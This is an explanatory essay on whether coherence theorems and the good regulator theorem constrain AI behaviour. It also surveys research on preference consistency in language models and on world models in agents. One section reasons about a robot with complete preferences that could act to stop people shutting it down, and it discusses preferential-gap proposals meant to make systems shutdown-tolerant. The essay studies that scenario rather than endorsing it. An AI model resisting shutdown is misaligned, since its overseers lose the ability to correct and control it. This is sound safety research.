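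Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI system usually has easier methods than a money pump. A fraudster can lie to it, and a better-informed investor can sell it bad assets, however consistent its preferences are. Checking that its preferences are consistent across every possible gamble also takes computing power that developers could use to make it harder to deceive. A system with cyclic preferences may not want to fix them either. If it prefers C to A and could remove the cycle only by building a successor that prefers A to C, the successor would pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers worse.

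These considerations don't show that exploitation is harmless. Training and competition would probably remove weaknesses that often lead to losses. But, as Shimi's point about selection theorems implies, this only gives us reason to expect consistency in the kinds of trade a system actually faces. Under Gustafsson's argument, preferences are irrational if they would lead to exploitation in any possible situation, even one the system never faces.

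### What completeness contributes

Whether completeness is a harmless simplification depends on the conclusion we want to draw. If we want to conclude that an agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities, completeness behaves like a tractability assumption. When we dropped it in the holiday example, the single utility of 0.7 became a range from 0.5 to 0.8. We recover the original result as that range shrinks, so the conclusion weakens gradually, as Duhem wanted.

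The assumption that all options can be compared matters when the conclusion is that an AI system will resist being shut down. Suppose the warehouse robot has complete preferences and is indifferent between being shut down now and delivering ten more parcels. It then prefers delivering eleven parcels to being shut down, and being shut down to delivering nine. If it expects to deliver eleven, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the off switch, and if it expects to deliver nine, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If it has a gap between being shut down and delivering any of these numbers, it has neither reason, though it still prefers more parcels to fewer. Thornley has proposed building AI systems with gaps of this kind so that they will let people shut them down.

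The conclusion of that argument depends on completeness, which makes being shut down comparable with the system's other goals. The money pump was supposed to give doubters a reason to accept completeness, but it does so only for agents that ignore what they have already turned down.

Continuity can matter just as much. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. Such a person would pay a fixed amount to avoid a risk of one in a billion or even less. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, and Gustafsson concedes that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes to take advantage of this by giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over a robot's other tasks.

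*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that a theorem about an agent's standing preferences doesn't describe an agent that someone has just asked to shut down. Even if an agent's preferences are complete, saying that it maximises some utility function may not rule out any behaviour.

Researchers can test whether trained systems have preferential gaps. If a system picks each option about half the time when forced to choose between two, as in the questions Mazeika and colleagues asked, it could either have a gap or be indifferent. To tell which, the researcher would also have to improve one option slightly and ask again. An indifferent system should start to favour the improved option, while a system with a gap should keep choosing as before until the improvement is large enough for it to prefer that option.

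## Whether maximising a utility function rules out any behaviour

Suppose the money pump arguments succeed, and an AI system satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It then maximises expected utility for some utility function. This alone doesn't rule out any behaviour, because for any behaviour, we can write down a utility function that it maximises.

### A utility function for every policy

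A *history* is a complete record of what an agent observes and does. For any policy that fixes one action for each situation, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history the policy could produce and 0 to every other history. The policy's expected utility is then 1, the maximum possible. Any policy that would act differently in practice sometimes produces a history with utility 0, so its expected utility is lower.

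The hasty warehouse robot, which tries to deliver every time, can produce three histories: its second delivery fails, its third fails, or all three succeed. When we counted parcels, its policy fell 0.25 short of the best. If we instead assign a utility of 1 to those three histories and 0 to all others, its policy is optimal, and the careful policy scores 0 because its history includes a recharge. A robot that recharges three times and delivers nothing is also optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to that history alone.

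The conclusion that the robot maximises some utility function over histories is vacuous, because no behaviour would make it false. It also doesn't help us predict anything, since we had to know the robot's policy before we could write down the function. The axioms do restrict how an agent would rank hypothetical gambles between histories, but an agent lives through only one history, so we observe almost none of those rankings.

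Rohin Shah used this construction to argue that coherence theorems alone don't show that advanced AI will be dangerous. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals. His examples include a robot that twitches at random and an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". Both maximise a utility function, but neither gathers resources or resists shutdown. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah himself thinks developers may well build goal-directed systems, but he argues that this expectation depends on facts about developers and training that aren't part of the theorem.

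### Describing outcomes finely enough

The AI researcher Richard Ngo developed Shah's point in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the agent has spent $150 to end up where it started, so its preferences form a cycle. If an outcome is a whole history, the agent may prefer making the round trip to staying put, and its preferences need not form a cycle.

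No theorem requires outcomes to be momentary states, and Ngo argues that this restriction would exclude reasonable goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to settle whether she has succeeded, since records can disappear or be false.

The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because it is older and remembers the trip. When someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we call her inconsistent only because we ignore that she now remembers refusing. A theorem about states therefore rules out behaviour only after somebody has decided which differences between states to ignore. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour. He later added that he stood by the overall argument but was no longer confident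 that his two definitions of an outcome were useful.

Philosophers had already met this difficulty. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) reviews an example that John Broome published in 1991. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. His preferences form a cycle, yet he seems reasonable. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. Maurice then ranks staying at home without being a coward first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home as a coward last.

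The same method removes any cycle. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into two outcomes and rank "A when the alternative was B" at the top and "A when the alternative was C" at the bottom. Filipović applies this to an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we may always redescribe outcomes like this, transitivity doesn't rule out any behaviour.

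Broome's remedy was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice may meet that condition, but we have to decide what it is rational to care about, which most decision theorists had hoped to avoid. In 1996 James Dreier proposed a test that uses only the agent's own preferences. We ask Maurice whether he would rather go mountaineering or stay at home having turned down Rome. Nobody could offer him this choice, because staying at home would then mean turning down mountaineering. But if he says he would stay at home, his cycle of preferences reflects something he cares about.

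Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects using the case of Mauricette, who has the same preference cycle as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and likes Rome better than the mountains, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would choose mountaineering in Dreier's test and so fail it, though her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou thinks standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice includes everything the agent finds relevant, and provides no way to check this.

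Broome's remedy is even less help with an AI system, because it concerns what an agent may rationally care about, and we want to know what a trained system actually cares about.

### When only the end counts

In reply to the triviality result, John Wentworth argues that coherence theorems rule out some behaviour once we fix in advance what counts as an outcome. He and David Lorell give a small example in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). An agent moves from state to state until a fixed final time, and its present state and action determine its next state. Each final state has a value, and nothing earlier has value of its own. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value, in which case every policy is optimal.

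Suppose the warehouse robot finishes its shift in bay A or bay B, and can reach both bays from either end of the building. From the north end it goes to A, and from the south end it goes to B. If only the final bay counts, the first choice is optimal only if A has at least as much utility as B, and the second only if B has at least as much as A. Both choices are therefore optimal only if the bays have equal utility, which gives the robot no reason to aim for either. If the route counts too, there are four outcomes. We can make the robot's choices the only optimal ones by assigning a utility of 1 to starting north and ending in A, and to starting south and ending in B, and 0 to the other two outcomes.

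The general proof works backwards from the final states. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it, so an optimal policy always moves to the available state with the highest value. Suppose that at some step the policy chooses X over Y from one state and Y over X from another. Then X and Y must have equal value. The final states the agent reaches from X and from Y, which may differ, must also have equal value.

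Each inconsistency of this kind forces two final states to have the same value. If these equalities connect all the final states, directly or through others, every final state must have the same value. Otherwise, we can group the final states that must be equal, rank the groups to match the agent's choices, and assign utilities in that order. The policy is optimal for the resulting utility function. The theorem therefore rules out exactly the policies whose inconsistencies connect every final state. One of these is the policy of always staying put when every other state is reachable. Staying in A requires A to be at least as valuable as B, and staying in B requires the reverse, so the two must have equal value. The same holds for every other pair.

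The theorem no longer rules out the robot's inconsistent choices between A and B if we add a third bay, C, which the robot can always reach but never uses. The same choices are then optimal if A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0.

The theorem rules out some behaviour only because it assumes that nothing before the end has value. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if we could reward the earlier steps however we liked, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does. They compare this to electricity, where the right arrangement of charges can produce any electric field, but only certain fields are possible in a region with no charges.

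The proof doesn't involve a trader, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would try to exploit the agent. The result also weakens gradually, as Duhem required. If a policy comes within a small amount ε of the best possible value from every state, two final states that an inconsistency ties together can differ in value by at most ε, and two linked by a chain of ten such ties can differ by at most 10ε. But the proof requires that the agent know its present state and have no memory apart from that state. The theorem also assumes that all final states are comparable, because it gives each one a numerical value.

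A reader who commented on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why a superintelligent system should belong to this restricted class of utility maximisers. The objection seems right, because fixing the outcomes makes the theorem informative but adds a substantial assumption that needs its own evidence. Some of that evidence can come from how developers train the system. If they reward only a final result, such as a program that passes its tests, a policy that wastes steps going in circles may run out of time and score worse. If they also reward courtesy or following the right procedure, the steps themselves have value and the theorem doesn't apply.

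### A pressure instead of a proof

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts accepts that consistency is logically compatible with any behaviour, but argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that what matters is how likely each behaviour is. She also distinguishes behaviour that an observer can describe as consistent from behaviour that is consistent with the agent's actual preferences.

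In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could describe the program as maximising a utility function that ranks exactly this series of purchases highest. But suppose the mechanisms that produce its choices favour both gym access and money, and weigh them differently each time. The program then has a reason to change by its own standards, and so do its developers. Such changes would alter its behaviour, even though the old behaviour already maximised a utility function.

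Grace expects these changes to make systems more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for one intricate sequence of swaps. It will also waste less, so it will push more effectively in one direction. But she doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. Her argument may also not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

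The triviality result doesn't refute this argument, because Grace isn't claiming that consistency logically implies having goals. But her argument depends mainly on guesses about how systems change, and on the system having internal preferences that we can distinguish from its behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence for such preferences. They trained linear probes (simple statistical predictors) to read an LLM's utilities from its internal activity. In larger LLMs, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This shows that the internal activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the LLM uses that information to decide.

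### What the tests on language models assume

An LLM can fail a consistency test because researchers choose the outcomes before they ask the questions. If an LLM answered at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form cycles, since two of the eight possible sets of answers to three pairwise questions are cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in under 1% of triples for the largest LLMs, far fewer than random answers would produce.

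They also tested whether the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, matched the average utility of its outcomes. The match was closer in larger LLMs. Another test used 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that led to two endings with different probabilities. In larger LLMs, the value of a starting situation more closely matched the values of its likely endings. This match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so their method doesn't produce a match automatically.

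Each of these results depends on what the researchers treat as the same outcome. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, which treats an option's position as irrelevant. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often favoured whichever option was labelled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". In those cases, the LLMs acted much like Shah's agent that always takes option "A". Pooling turns such answers into near-indifference.

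Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested what pooling can hide. They gave five LLMs pairs of short stories, each about a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, giving 12 sets of choices per LLM and 60 in all. They took each LLM's choice probabilities from the first word or symbol of its answer, before it did any reasoning.

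In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the LLM's more likely answer to every question. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard, which required the LLM to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Still, 36 sets is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and random answers would fit some ranking only about 0.24% of the time (5,040 in 2,097,152).

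But the rankings were unstable. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the sixth worst. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each LLM, four of the five LLMs appeared to have a single consistent ranking, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets.

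Averaging an LLM's choices across sets of questions can create a ranking that is absent from each set. For example, an LLM might pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60% in one set of questions. In another, it might pick B over A 60% of the time, C over B 60% and A over C 90%. The majority choices form a cycle in both sets. But on average, the LLM picks A over B 65% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 65%, which looks like a consistent preference for A, then B, then C.

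Averaging can also create cycles, as when three directors with consistent but different rankings vote. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that something similar happens inside LLMs. They asked seven LLMs to compare 50 items in each of four areas: which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. They used four wordings and presented the items in each pair in both orders.

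If an LLM has one ranking and equally noisy judgements of every item, and it picks X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, it should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly all the LLMs broke this rule in every area by more than chance would explain, and violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

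Chawla and colleagues present this as a problem for Mazeika and colleagues' method, but that method allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others, so it can account for some of the milder violations. Suppose X is always worth 2, Y is always worth 1, and Z is worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of 10. The LLM then picks X over Y every time, but picks X over Z only 58% of the time, which breaks the rule. But no model of this kind can account for a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

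A mixture of several rankings often predicted the LLMs' choices better than a single one, but it is less clear that these rankings represent competing values. On the runaway-car question, predicting Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one ranking, while predicting GPT-OSS 20B's took the equivalent of about four. But predicting OLMo 3 7B's choices about the populations of cities, which are a matter of fact, took nearly five. Some of what looks like a conflict of values may therefore be inconsistent error. The method also became less reliable at five rankings in the researchers' checks.

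*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* contains a test that bears directly on Broome's problem. It checks whether an LLM's odds of choosing option A over option B stay the same when a third option, C, is added that is worse than both in average payoff and risk. If we treated "A when C is also available" as a new outcome, as we did for Maurice, no LLM could fail this test.

| Test | What counts as an outcome | What doesn't count as part of it |
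|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | A short description of a state of the world | Its position, its label and any surrounding task |
| Wasson and colleagues | A story about the violation of one principle | The other story in the pair |
| Chawla and colleagues | A joke, person, city or isotope | The item it is compared with, the wording and the order |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | An option in a menu | The rest of the menu |

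### Whether the measurements need the theorem

Once researchers have found that an LLM's comparisons on a finite list are complete and have no cycles, they can assign utilities by counting, as in the proof at the start. For that LLM and that list, they don't need the coherence argument that an inconsistent system would lose money. They still need it for systems that nobody can test yet, and for choices unlike the ones they have tried.

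Defenders of the argument predict that more capable systems will be more consistent, and larger LLMs are more consistent, but there is a simpler explanation for some of the increase. An LLM that knows how many people live in each American city will rank the cities consistently by population, even if it wants nothing and nobody has exploited its earlier mistakes. A single ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's answers about the cities. Larger LLMs may likewise rank states of the world more consistently because they have learned more about how people usually rank them.

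A forced choice also doesn't resemble the situation in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, where an agent acts now to influence something later. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition comes closer, and there the LLMs' rankings made no detectable difference to their work. The LLMs did respond to some consequences, though. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work they did with no outcome at stake.

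A more direct test would use the robot's two bays. Researchers could train some systems by rewarding only where they finish and others by rewarding each step, then give both groups several routes to the same final states. If the first group chose more consistently across routes it had never practised, that would be evidence that training for final results produces the kind of agent the theorem describes.

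## The good regulator theorem and the meaning of "model"

The coherence theorems concern what an agent pursues, while other theorems concern what an agent must contain to succeed. One of the oldest of these comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anything that controls a system well has to model it. They proved something much weaker, mostly because of how they defined "model".

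### What Conant and Ashby proved

A regulator responds to the state of a system with an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. One could call a regulator good if the outcomes stay within some desirable set. Conant and Ashby mentioned this standard but chose another, which is that the outcomes should be as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by *entropy*. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

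H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. The best regulators make the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

Suppose a regulator varies between two actions in the same state, and the actions lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always taking the action that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. So the best regulators never randomise between outcomes. They might still randomise between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function of the state, which is all the theorem proves.

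Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a "model" of the system, because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". This requires little. Suppose, for example, that a warehouse is hot or cold each morning with equal probability, and a regulator opens or closes a vent. The outcome is whether the warehouse is comfortable, which it is if the vent is open on a hot morning or closed on a cold one. We could instead take the outcome to be whether the air is fresh, which depends only on whether the vent is open. The table gives the entropy for the four regulators that don't randomise.

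| Regulator | If the outcome is comfort | If the outcome is fresh air |
|---|---|---|
| Opens when hot, closes when cold | 0 bits (always comfortable) | 1 bit |
| Closes when hot, opens when cold | 0 bits (never comfortable) | 1 bit |
| Always opens | 1 bit | 0 bits (always fresh) |
| Always closes | 1 bit | 0 bits (never fresh) |

The best regulators track the temperature when the outcome is comfort, but ignore it when the outcome is fresh air, since tracking it would then make the outcome as unpredictable as possible. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model if its action is a function of the system's state, and a rule that gives the same action in every state is still such a function. A vent fixed open is therefore a "model" of the warehouse in their sense.

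A regulator can also count as "good" while producing a bad outcome, since a warehouse that is uncomfortable every morning is perfectly predictable. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later extension, defends the use of entropy because achieving a goal often requires narrowing the range of outcomes, though narrowing the range isn't enough to achieve the goal.

Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that all the best regulators produce the same probabilities of outcomes, which is false in both columns of the table. They thought this assumption only simplified the proof. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a more general result without it, so this tractability assumption was harmless.

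### The claim that people cite

Conant and Ashby concluded that model-making was now compulsory for anyone designing a regulator, and that the brain must model its environment. Their abstract describes the regulator as isomorphic with the system, which would normally mean a one-to-one correspondence, but the nailed-open vent has one action for two states. They accepted that some equally successful regulators are not "models", only needlessly complex, which contradicts the word "every" in their title. They remarked that adjusting the definitions could make practically any assertion true, including their title, but they believed that their own definition picked out a case worth stating.

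Later writers often repeat the original paper's title as its result. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the theorem as proof that every effective regulator must be a model of its system. According to *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), the theorem means that any organism capable of adaptive control must have or embody a model of its environment. *Business World Model* (2026) takes the idea of a world model to be that good control needs an internal model that makes predictions, and treats the original paper's title as a neat summary of where that idea came from.

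Whether a thermostat contains a model depends on what "model" means. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that the theorem doesn't support machine consciousness, because a thermostat contains a model of room temperature and nobody thinks it is conscious. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything. Both can be right, because a thermostat has a model in the weak sense that its action depends on the temperature, but it can't predict how the temperature will change.

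A constant policy can be enough for immediate control, which Nayebi calls a classic pitfall of the good regulator theorem. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, judge the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. They also deny that perfect performance implies a world model, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table. Their definition of a world model requires that a simple function can read the state of the world from a network's internal activity. They add checks that the state wasn't already easy to read from the input and that the network uses the information.

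Control theorists have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Ruffini (2025) describes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* as the rigorous statement that fills a similar role. For certain linear systems, a controller that cancels a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady vibration, for example, it needs a part that can oscillate at the same frequency. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle*, an introduction to one version of the result, still thought the theorem assumed its conclusion. The introduction's author largely agreed, but replied that the theorists claim their assumptions hold naturally whenever a controller is doing its job.

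### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, who proposed the programme of selection theorems, thought Conant and Ashby's paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. One fault he identified in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) is that the proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. A regulator that copied its input to its output would therefore count as a "model".

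He first gave the regulator only an observation that carries some information about the state, and had it maximise expected utility. If two observations imply the same probabilities for the state, the same action is best after both. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it calculated those probabilities and acted on them alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the corresponding result when the goal is lowest entropy, and allows outcomes to be partly random. The theorem still holds with imperfect observation and chance, but neither change affects the definition its conclusion depends on. The nailed-open vent still meets that definition, and none of these versions constrains what is inside the regulator.

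In Wentworth's main repair of the good regulator theorem, the regulator receives an observation, stores some information about it and then loses access to the original. It learns which task it faces only after that. Storing information uses resources, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.

Suppose the warehouse's sensors give one of four readings in the evening. In the morning, the regulator has to either set the vent or decide whether to order ice. Ice costs $3 and saves $4 worth of goods on a hot day, so it is worth ordering only if the chance of a hot day is above 75%.

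| Evening reading | Chance of a hot day | Best vent setting | Order ice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Open | Yes |
| B | 90% | Open | Yes |
| C | 60% | Open | No |
| D | 20% | Closed | No |

If the vent were the only task, the regulator would need to store only whether the reading was D. Because it may also have to decide about ice, it must distinguish C from A and B as well. It never needs to distinguish A from B, and recording that difference would waste storage space.

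Wentworth proved this in general, for tasks so varied that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states changes the best decision in at least one of them. The regulator must store different things for observations that imply different probabilities, or it will do worse on some task, and storing different things for observations that imply the same probabilities wastes memory. Its memory therefore corresponds exactly to those probabilities. "Model" now means a record of everything the observation reveals about the state and nothing else, and a regulator that ignores its observations no longer qualifies.

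A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* pointed out that the memory alone doesn't hold the probabilities. In the example, the regulator could store just the labels 1, 2 and 3. To learn what the labels mean, we would also have to see how the regulator uses them. With only these two tasks, we would learn that label 1 means a chance above 75%, but not that the chance is 90%.

### Evidence from trained networks

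Wentworth expected his result to apply to most neural network designs, but said it would take careful work to decide which parts of each design correspond to the observation, the memory and the task. Some experiments fit the result's general idea. For example, Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks with memory to estimate the value of actions when they couldn't observe the whole state. As training went on, the networks' memory carried more information about the probabilities of facts relevant to control and less about the probabilities of irrelevant facts.

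In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues proved a related theorem. If two hidden settings require different actions in the same place, an agent that performs nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents there. They tested small agents in a corridor that leads to a fork, with instructions to reach either the upper or the lower end. In one setting, the up and down controls were reversed, which an agent could discover only by trying them. Agents without memory succeeded 19% of the time, and agents with memory 75% to 88%.

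Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict the setting from each agent's internal activity. When agents first reached the fork, the predictions were no better than chance. On later visits, they were 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and 50% accurate for those without. These agents don't strictly satisfy the theorem's premise, because the theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each setting, and an agent at the fork for the first time can't know which setting it is in. The experiment still shows agents retaining a hidden fact once they have discovered it and need it to act.

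### A doorstop with beliefs

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model inside, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby's title. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that covers such agents. They call an agent a good regulator if, from a suitable start, it keeps itself and its environment within a chosen set of good situations forever. To show that it does, we have to find a *regulating set*, a collection of good situations that each lead to another in the collection.

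A thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. It turns the heater on at 19 and off at 22. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat's regulating set has six situations: heater on at 19, 20 or 21, and heater off at 22, 21 or 20.

An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21, and when it is off, that the temperature is 20, 21 or 22. These beliefs change in a reasonable way. Someone who believed that the temperature was 19, 20 or 21, and then felt the room warm by a degree without reaching 22, would conclude that it was now 20 or 21. The thermostat still "believes" that it is 19, 20 or 21. This is less precise, but it still counts as consistent because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

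Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way and those beliefs always imply that its goal is met. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this holds for every good regulator, including needlessly complex ones. But a "model" is now an interpretation that the observer chooses, and it may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its one belief never changes, whereas a detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model.

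Ruffini gives "model" yet another meaning, by which a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program lets us describe the world's program more briefly. He assumes that shorter programs are more probable, and proves that the more a regulator simplifies the world's output, the less likely the two programs are to have little in common. The result therefore allows for exceptions among good regulators.

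### Applying the six questions

| Question | Conant and Ashby | Wentworth | Virgo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion rule anything out? | Only randomising | Storing too little or too much | Nothing beyond failure to regulate |
| Does a definition or premise contain it? | Yes, the definition of "model" | Partly, the premise about varied tasks | Yes, the definition of beliefs |
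| Which assumption does the work? | Simplicity | Varied tasks and costly memory | The existence of a regulating set |
| Does it survive redescription? | The function does, but tracking may not | Only if some task depends on each new distinction | The beliefs change with the observer's choices |
| Does it weaken gradually? | Yes | Yes, but rare tasks have little effect | Not as stated, since success must be perfect |
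| Does it match the popular claim? | No | In part | No |

The fourth answer for Conant and Ashby depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose we treat "comfortable on a hot day" and "comfortable on a cold day" as different outcomes, and split "uncomfortable" the same way. All four regulators in the vent example then produce outcomes with an entropy of 1 bit, so by this measure tracking the temperature is no better than leaving the vent open.

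Wentworth's premise about varied tasks is close to his conclusion about the regulator's memory, since it requires every difference in the probabilities to matter for some decision. But we can examine the tasks without looking inside the regulator, so the theorem gives someone who doubts the conclusion a new reason to accept it. The assumption that the regulator has reason to keep its memory small is also substantial. A language model that can look back over its whole prompt has less need to compress it into a record of the world's state.

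Even when all the premises hold, Wentworth's regulator only needs to store the probabilities of the system's states. People who make the popular claim usually mean that an agent can also predict how its surroundings would respond to its actions. That is closer to what later theorems show can be recovered from an agent's behaviour, as in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

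His conclusion also requires the best possible decisions, and it can fail when decisions are even slightly worse. Suppose the four evening readings are equally common and the regulator stops distinguishing C from A and B. It will then order ice after all three, because the average chance of a hot day is 80%. After reading C this loses 60 cents on average, or 15 cents per day on which ice is the task. If ice is the task one day in a hundred, the average loss is only 0.15 cents a day, and training might never correct the mistake. To predict what a trained system stores, a researcher therefore needs to know how often its tasks depended on a distinction and how much ignoring it would hurt performance.

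## Theorems that competent agents must contain a world model

Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is so weak that a vent fixed open counts as a model of a warehouse. Since 2024, several researchers have proved the stronger conclusion that an observer can work out from a competent agent's choices how likely its actions are to have various effects. The first results needed strong assumptions. Later papers weakened some of them and calculated how this changed the conclusion, which makes the sequence an unusually clear case of de-idealization.

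### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, knowing what has changed in its environment. They proved that if the agent decides well after a large enough range of changes, its decisions determine a causal model of the environment. A causal model records which variables influence which others and with what probabilities, so one can use it to predict the effects of an intervention.

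Suppose a doctor has to judge which patients have an infection. Infection and fever usually occur together, but records of who has which don't show which causes the other. The doctor then moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that removes fever. The drug leaves infections as common as before if infection causes fever, but prevents some of them if fever causes infection. A doctor who judges well in both wards must have the direction of causation right, and an observer can tell that direction from the doctor's judgements.

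Changes that affect only some patients reveal the probabilities. Suppose 30% of patients have an infection, and the doctor can't examine them and must make the same guess about everyone. An outbreak then infects a fraction λ of the ward at random. The infected proportion is now λ + 0.3(1 − λ), so the best guess changes from "not infected" to "infected" when λ passes about 0.29. An observer who sees the guess change there can solve for the original 30%.

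The observer recovers the causal model exactly if the agent's decisions are optimal, except in rare, finely balanced environments. When the decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak influences. Richens and Everitt measured this error in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

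The proof assumes that the decision does not affect the other variables that determine its payoff, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for a robot moving parcels. Richens and Everitt say this mainly simplifies the proofs, so it is a tractability assumption, and they expect it can be removed. The proof also makes the substantial assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in its environment, including hidden ones, which is a lot to ask of a doctor or an AI system.

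### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the agent's goals instead. The agent's actions now change the environment, which has finitely many states and fixed *transition probabilities*, the chances of reaching each possible next state after a given action in a given state. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees the current state, and never chooses at random.

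A goal is a series of steps, or a choice between several series. In their example, a maintenance robot has to either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer. If a competent robot goes looking for the engineer, we learn something about how likely each plan was to work. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest series. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine each transition probability p with an error of at most

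√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

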